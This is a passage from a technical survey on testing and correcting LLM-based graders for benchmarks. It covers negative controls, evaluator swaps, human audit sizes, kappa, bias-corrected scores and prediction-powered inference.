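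Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of solutions that researchers had deliberately corrupted, but it also rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Much of its success on the negative controls may therefore have come from a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they were correct. It is also worth including answers with small numerical errors, because the audit of mathematics checkers found one checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

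Cutting a response short is the most direct test of whether a grader fills in missing work, and a later cut makes the test harder. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled each one wrong and added them to the training data for two new graders. These graders then accepted almost no blanks or stock phrases, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human markers. But a first sentence gives a grader little to finish. A harder control removes only the last step, so that a single division may be enough to complete the solution. The cut should come before the answer first appears, so that the remaining text doesn't state it. If the grader accepts more responses as the cut moves towards the end, it is probably completing the work.

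An evaluator that fails this control may need separate labels for responses that don't give a usable answer. The grading prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025), for example, has labels for incomplete, repetitive and refused responses. In *LogicSkills* (2026), Rabern, Mondorf and Plank trained a small Llama model on two logic tasks and tested it on a third, where its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Because their extractor could return "Indeterminate", they could see that the share of responses that settled on an answer had fallen from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses had fallen only from 37.7% to 35.0%. An extractor that filled in the missing answers would have hidden that the model had mainly become less likely to settle on an answer.

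### Swapping the evaluator model

Controls are partly artificial, so designers also need a test on real responses. They can save the candidates' responses and have several evaluator models grade the same text, so that any difference in score comes from the evaluators. Yan and colleagues did this on GPQA-Diamond with three frontier models, each of which served as candidate, projector and judge. The judge only had to mark each response correct or incorrect, not choose an answer option.

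| Candidate | Role of evaluator | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | GPT-4.1 | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | projector | 67.7 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | projector | 72.2 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | projector | 58.6 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | judge | 52.5 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | judge | 53.5 | 64.1 | 56.1 | 10.6 |
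| GPT-4.1 | judge | 43.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 6.6 |

Changing the projector moved a score by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and changing the judge moved it by 5.6 to 10.6. The judge also had the larger effect for the six older open-weight models on GPQA-Main, where changing the projector moved a score by 2.2 to 5.8 points and changing the judge moved it by 9.6 to 27.0.

One of the judge figures is uncertain. The table shows the reasoning version of DeepSeek accepting 64.1% of its own responses, but another table in the same paper gives 76.8% for this and 64.1% for the model's standard test. The second table probably swaps the two numbers. If so, the reasoning model lost 5.1 points when the options were hidden, rather than gaining 7.6. The other two frontier models also lost points.

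Other evaluations have found even closer agreement between graders. Scores on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, were very close when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-5.1 as the grader. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,634 responses and rejected six of the 1,491 that Grok 4.3 had marked correct.

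### Why evaluators can agree and still be wrong

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of wrong responses. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of the wrong responses, and comparing their marks will expose the problem. If both accept the same 10%, they will never disagree on wrong responses, even though the repair rate is just as high. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also warn that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be inaccurate.

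Different models are especially likely to make the same repairs, because models that replace a response's answer with their own will tend to arrive at the right one, whereas they may misread a response in different ways. The small range for frontier projectors could therefore mean that all three read the responses faithfully, or that all three could solve many of the same questions.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about teaching children to read, takes the majority verdict of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This protects against one judge's peculiarities. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), this implies an average correlation ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation,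 three judges would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes.

It is more informative to compare a strong evaluator with something that can't solve the questions, such as a text rule or a very small model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam in mathematics, compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of text rules. Candidates made 95,072 attempts at questions with whole-number answers. The rules could find a final answer in 70,431 of these attempts, and GPT-5 agreed with the rules on 99.31% of those.

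GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 cases and stricter in 132. Chance is very unlikely to produce so uneven a split, although the paper concludes that the judge had no systematic tendency in either direction. The net effect was only 0.3 points. Some of the 351 may be right answers that the rules misread, and a person would have to read them to find out. The comparison also leaves out the 24,641 attempts in which the rules found no answer, which is a bigger limitation. These will include unfinished responses, which a capable judge is most likely to repair.

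### What a human audit can prove

Human readers are the only check that doesn't depend on another model, but their time is expensive and most audits are small. Rabern and colleagues audited the GPT-4o extractor in *LogicSkills* on a random sample of 100 responses. GPT-4o itself compared each response with the extracted answer and flagged five of the extractions as possibly unfaithful. A person then read those five and ten of the others.

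The person found one clear error, where the extractor kept the old version of a part of the answer that the candidate had revised. In a second case, the extractor copied a malformed formula without repairing it. Rabern and colleagues count this as a possible failure because their pipeline is meant to tidy up formulas, but under a stricter convention the extractor was right to leave it unchanged. The other three responses contradicted themselves. The paper reports an accuracy of 98% to 99%, but 85 of the 100 responses were not read by a person, and GPT-4o may have missed its own extraction errors when it did the check.

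*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces a collection of 54 benchmarks called BenchHub, checked how often its rule-based extractor missed valid answers. At first the extractor failed on 98% of the Korean responses from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, compared with 13% of its English ones. The researchers improved the rules until every model's failure rate was below 15%, then read 160 of the remaining failures. Only two contained a valid answer that the extractor had missed. This is good evidence that the rules now miss few right answers. The audit didn't measure how often they credit wrong ones, because nobody checked the responses from which the extractor returned an answer.

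*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models find facts in long texts, had a person grade 60 responses without seeing the judge's marks. The person and the judge agreed on 59.

The last column below gives the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with each result. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding so few errors in a random sample.

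| Audit | Errors found | Cases read | Error rate found | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LogicSkills*, if a person had read every case | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| *LogicSkills*, unflagged cases that a person read | 0 | 10 | 0% | 26% |
| *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* | 2 | 160 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| *Not All Needles Are Found* | 1 | 60 | 1.7% | 7.7% |

If an audit finds one error in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 5%, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. If it finds no errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (the rule of three), so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

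A sample of 100 is enough to find a serious fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that human reviewers inspected 100 GSM8K questions as graded by HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University, and found about 30 of them invalid. Faulty grading was the cause in 93.3% of those cases.

An overall agreement rate can also hide how little evidence there is about repairs. If a candidate is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 responses contains only about 20 that deserve no credit. Even if the grader rejects all 20, its repair rate could still be as high as 14%. Auditors can avoid this by sampling accepted and rejected responses separately and reporting all four combinations of the grader's mark and the human's. *Beyond Case Law* reports all four, so readers can calculate both of its grader's error rates.

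### A procedure for testing a grading step

DeShong and colleagues screened judges for an AI dental hygiene coach in stages, each with a decision rule. They started with cheap automatic checks and left expert marking, which they have not yet done, until last. The same order suits right-or-wrong grading.

1. Write down what counts as a stated answer, including the conventions for contradictory and unfinished responses. Set the largest acceptable loss and repair rates before seeing any results.
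2. Record how each response got its mark. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* labels every mark as the work of a text rule, a judge or a fallback judge, or as unscored. Compare these shares across candidates, and look for missing marks and truncated responses.
3. Run at least 300 positive controls through the whole pipeline. Use right answers that people have confirmed, in the formats that the candidates really use.
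4. Run all five negative controls and report a separate repair rate for each. Include wrong and unfinished responses from the strongest and weakest candidates. If a rate is too high, change the prompt or the evaluator's input and repeat both sets of controls, since a stricter grader may also reject more right answers.
5. Grade the same saved responses with a second strong evaluator and with a rule or a very small model. Read the responses on which the verdicts differ, even if the total scores are close.
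6. Have two people mark a random sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts or each other's. Draw separately from accepted, rejected and unfinished responses, and give the number of cases with every error rate.
7. Keep the controls and a set of saved responses, and rerun them whenever the evaluator, the prompt or the code changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos once repeated a baseline test and found that 1.1% of responses lacked the requested answer line, where the earlier figure had been 24%. Rescoring the old responses gave 24.1% again, so the scorer had not changed. The cause was a default setting that had switched off the model's reasoning.

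## Measuring agreement and correcting the score

Evaluators use controls and human audits to count a grader's right and wrong verdicts. These counts help them decide whether the grader is good enough, usually by calculating how often it agrees with people. Evaluators can also use the counts to correct the benchmark score for the grader's remaining mistakes.

### Repeatable, in agreement with people, or right

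A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it marks the same response. It agrees with people if its verdicts match those of human markers. It is right if it credits every response that deserves credit and no others. A repeatable grader can still be wrong. For example, it might always finish the division in an incomplete response to the runner question and then accept the response.

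Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found graders that were consistent but biased. They had 21 language models choose the better of two responses, and showed each pair in both orders to measure position bias, the tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. All the graders ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high test-retest reliability was expected and is weak evidence of quality.

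Agreement with people is better evidence, but its value depends on the quality of the human marks. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that early studies of LLM judges relied on convergent validity, which means accepting a new measure because it correlates with an established one. This fails if the established measure is unsound or if the two measures assess different things. Researchers using SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, gave LLM judges different definitions of "fluency" and different rating scales from those the human raters had used.

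### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each marker accepts and rejects responses overall. Suppose people and a grader mark the same 100 responses from a strong candidate.

| Human mark | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
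|---|---|---|
| Right (90 responses) | 86 | 4 |
| Not right (10 responses) | 6 | 4 |

The people and the grader agree on 90 of the 100 responses. The people accept 90% and the grader accepts 92%, so by chance they would both accept 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of responses and both reject 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%. The expected chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.836, and kappa is 0.39. The grader credits six of the ten responses that the people rejected, a repair rate of 60%. A program that accepted every response would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

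Kappa also changes with the share of the candidate's responses that are right, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. A grader that makes each kind of error 10% of the time has a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses are right, but 0.59 if 90% are. The factor 1 − m − r, known as Youden's J, depends only on the error rates and is 0.36 for the grader in the table.

A grader with high agreement can still produce a score with a large error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a grader with 90% agreement can misstate a score by up to 10 points, because its mistakes may all raise the score or all lower it. If the mistakes help one model and hurt another, the grader can reverse a true gap of almost 20 points. Without further assumptions, ranking models that differ by a few points would require agreement above 99% for each of them.

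Llama-3 70B answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the answer key for ten leading models badly distorted their ranking. A better model loses credit on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so such a judge can penalise improvement.

### How much the choice of benchmark and judge matters

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa on RewardBench, expert preferences from MT-Bench, and JudgeBench, which labels pairs of responses by objective correctness. The table shows five of the 21 graders.

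| Grader | MT-Bench: raw | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: raw | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 | 88.3% | 0.75 |
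| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 82.9% | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 33.8 and 41.3 points above kappa for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement of about one third, since a comparison can end in a win for either response or in a tie. But chance at that level explains only part of the gap. It would turn Gemini's 84.9% into a kappa of 0.77, and the actual kappa was 0.51. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.

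The rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places in the paper's table, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. The 21 kappas spanned 60.4 points on JudgeBench but only 13.5 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided the order on MT-Bench. JudgeBench is the closest of the three benchmarks to right-or-wrong grading, and GPT-4o, for years a popular judge, did poorly on it. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might grade better in normal use.

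*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. It compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, and in one, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On a separate set of 200 responses with three-level marks, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human marks less often than the smallest (53.0% against 59.5%), but the sample is too small to show which is better.

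The better judges had less position bias, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. A majority vote over repeated runs of one judge barely helped, because each run tended to make the same mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

On those 200 responses, the best judge's kappa with the human graders was 0.62, while the human graders' kappa with one another was 0.56. Once a judge agrees with human graders more than they agree with each other, a further rise in agreement is poor evidence that the judge is right more often.

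### Whether a grader can replace a human marker

If people disagree, it is unfair to expect a grader to match them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead compares the grader with each human marker in turn:

1. Set one marker aside, and use the other markers' judgments as the standard.
2. For each response, record whether the grader or the absent marker comes closer to that standard.
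3. Run a statistical test of whether the grader does at least as well as the marker, after an allowance, ε, for the grader's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every marker. The winning rate is the share of markers for whom the grader passes, and a rate of at least 0.5 justifies replacing a marker.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to essays on German law, where human marks vary widely. It cites a study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points. Its own test used 45 solutions to exam-style cases, of which people wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Each solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers, plus one from the person who had written the task.

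Measured against the blind reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini, the main grader, had a winning rate of 0.60 on the human-written solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 also reached 0.60, and the four other graders scored lower. Measured against the task creator's mark, GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on human-written solutions, but 0.00 on model-written ones. All six graders had a lower winning rate on the model-written solutions. A benchmark for language models consists entirely of model-written responses, so a grader that has passed on students' work may still be unfit for it.

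The samples are too small to be sure of either result. With five reviewers, the winning rate can only move in steps of 0.20, and the 95% interval around GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The test also counts a win only when the evidence is clear, so small samples lower the rate. Each reviewer marked only about nine of the 15 model-written solutions on average, while the test's creators recommend 50 to 100. A simpler measure, the correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's marks and the reviewers', does suggest a real decline, from 0.76 for human-written solutions to 0.64 for model-written ones.

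The original test requires several people to mark the same responses. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to data without shared markers by testing whether agreement among the human annotations stays about as high when the language model's annotations are included. Both versions measure whether the grader agrees with human markers, so a grader that makes the same mistake as the markers will pass. Passing also doesn't remove the grader's bias from the score.

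### The corrected score

Removing the bias takes one step of algebra. Since the observed score S is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r, it also equals r + p(1 − m − r). Subtracting r and dividing gives the true score:

p = (S − r) / (1 − m − r)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues propose the same estimator for language-model judges. If r is 10% and m is 2%, an observed score of 27.6% becomes (0.276 − 0.10) / 0.88, or 20%.

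In practice r and m are estimates from a limited number of controls, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. For independent samples, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[Var(S) + (1 − p)² Var(r) + p² Var(m)] / (1 − m − r)²

Suppose a grader accepts 400 of a candidate's 1,000 responses. On the controls, it accepts 10% of the responses that should fail and rejects 5% of those that should pass. The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 35.3%. The table shows how its 95% interval depends on the number of controls.

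| Basis of the estimate | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.0% | 37.0% to 43.0% |
| Error rates known exactly | 35.3% | 31.7% to 38.9% |
| 1,000 controls of each kind | 35.3% | 31.4% to 39.2% |
| 100 controls of each kind | 35.3% | 29.3% to 41.3% |
| 40 controls of each kind | 35.3% | 26.9% to 43.7% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the corrected score, because it accounts only for variation in which questions were in the test. With 100 controls of each kind, uncertainty about r accounts for more than half of the variance. Most of this candidate's responses are wrong, so the repair rate matters more than the loss rate, and extra negative controls would narrow the corrected interval faster than extra positive ones.

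A poor grader widens the interval further, because the formula divides by 1 − m − r. If that divisor is 0.3, an error of one point in S becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected score. If S is smaller than r, the formula gives a negative score, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from two reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new plausible values for the error rates. They also applied the correction to comparisons between two human reviewers, assuming the same error rates, although none of the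 164 pairs came from two human reviewers. They describe this assumption as plausible but untested.

When an evaluation only has to show that a failure rate is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the estimated error rates in a hypothesis test that controls the risk of passing a system that should fail.

### Why one correction may not suit every candidate

Using one pair of error rates for all candidates saves a lot of human marking. But the rates can differ between candidates even if the grader treats each type of response in the same way. Suppose the grader credits 3% of finished wrong answers and 30% of unfinished ones. It will then credit 8.4% of all failures for a candidate that leaves a fifth of them unfinished, and 16.5% for a candidate that leaves half unfinished.

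Suppose the first candidate has a true score of 42% and the second 40%, with a loss rate of 2% for both. Their observed scores are 46.0% and 49.1%, so the worse candidate appears to lead by about three points. Correcting both scores with the first candidate's rates gives 42.0% and 45.4%, which slightly increases the worse candidate's lead. Applying the same correction to every score widens the gaps but can't change the ranking, because a higher observed score always gives a higher corrected one.

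Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with one model's error rates can make the comparison less accurate. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, as judge, wrongly rejected 25.4% of Gemma's correct responses but only 1.2% of Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points, which would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was more accurate.

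Using separate judge error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. The judge was close to chance on Gemma's responses, so its grades provided almost no information for the correction.

This was a hard task for a judge, because Mistral Large had to decide whether the candidate's reasoning led to the correct option without seeing the final letter or a reference answer. A grader comparing a short answer with a verified reference should make far fewer mistakes, and smaller differences between candidates would then distort the scores less. Fiedler recommends estimating r and m for each candidate before sharing anything, and reporting the difference in 1 − m − r with its interval. Sharing can be unsafe even when that interval includes zero. It included zero on the mathematics questions,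 where the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a score without estimating r and m. People mark a random sample of the candidate's responses, and the grader marks both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is:

grader's score on the large set + (human score − grader's score) on the sample

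Suppose the grader marks 40% of 2,000 responses as correct. People and the grader then both mark another 100 responses. People mark 33 as correct and the grader marks 38, wrongly accepting seven and wrongly rejecting two. The grader's score on this sample is five percentage points too high, so subtracting five from 40% gives an estimate of 35%, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6.2 percentage points. The 100 human marks alone would have given an estimate of 33%, with an interval of about plus or minus 9.2 points.

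The method works whatever causes the grader's mistakes, as long as the sample is drawn at random from the same candidate's answers. Artificial controls can't replace this sample, because their mix of mistakes may not match the candidate's.

A bad grader can make the basic estimate less precise than the human marks alone. PPI++, a refinement, avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts less weight the less closely they follow the human marks. In Fiedler's test on law questions, Mistral Large judged 72.3% of Gemma's responses correct, but only 33.4% were. With about 180 human-marked responses from Gemma, PPI++ estimated 36.7%, with an interval from 29.2% to 44.8%. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true gap of 4.8. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ loses its advantage if candidates share the human marks,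 because it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, return to modelling the grader's error rates, but estimate p, m and r together. In the notation used here, the four possible outcomes for a response with both marks have probabilities p(1 − m) and pm for right responses, and (1 − p)r and (1 − p)(1 − r) for wrong ones. A response with only an automatic mark gets credit with probability S. They use maximum likelihood to find the values of p, m and r that make all the observed marks most probable.

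With few human marks, this method can produce implausible error rates. The researchers therefore restrict m and r to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-marked sample. Under the model's assumptions, each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. For example, if the grader rejects two of 20 right responses, m must lie between about 6% and 22%. The intervals narrow as people mark more responses.

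The restriction adds a small bias but reduces random error. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. When human marks were scarce, splitting the responses into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to about 30%. In the researchers' mathematical analysis, fixing the error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more data does not remove. Like PPI, the method needs human marks for each candidate.

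### How many human marks a grader can save

The correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the true marks limits how much any unbiased method can gain. Dorner and colleagues show that even unlimited verdicts can raise the effective number of human marks by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a grader can save at most half of the human marks.

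For example, a candidate might be right 90% of the time, and the grader's verdicts might also be right 90% of the time. If all the grader's mistakes are rejections of right answers, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human marks are worth at most 180 without the grader. If all its mistakes are acceptances of wrong answers, it accepts every answer, so its verdicts add no information.

The proof assumes that each response is either right or wrong, that the human marks are correct and come from a random sample, and that the method has no bias on average. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives scores on a continuous scale. The proof doesn't cover the method of Shen and colleagues, which accepts some bias, but that method's gains are too small to change the conclusion much. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models of the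 time judged much weaker ones.

The limit is less discouraging for benchmarks with reference answers. The accuracy of the verdicts is what counts, and a grader with a reliable reference can be accurate on questions it couldn't answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 was on the solar cell questions. The limit applies most directly when the grader has to work out the answer itself.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns the same relationship into a planning rule. A study that would need n human marks without an automatic grader needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with one. When ρ² is 0.7, 65 human marks and 2,000 automatic ones are enough to match the precision of 200 human marks alone, and adding more automatic marks can't bring the 65 below 60. Measuring a score near 50% to within three points takes about 1,070 human marks alone, so people would still need to do at least 320 even with this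 fairly good grader.

Kim also recommends having people mark more of the kinds of responses that the grader handles badly. In one example, two groups of 500 responses had ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, and the most efficient plan needed 33 human marks in the first group and 61 in the second. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, this approach saved at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, and barely 2% when the grader was only moderately better on one group. If a grader reads finished answers well but tends to complete unfinished ones, the unfinished responses are the obvious ones to sample more heavily. The analysis then has to weight each human mark by the inverse of the response's chance of selection, or the unfinished responses will count for too much in the score.
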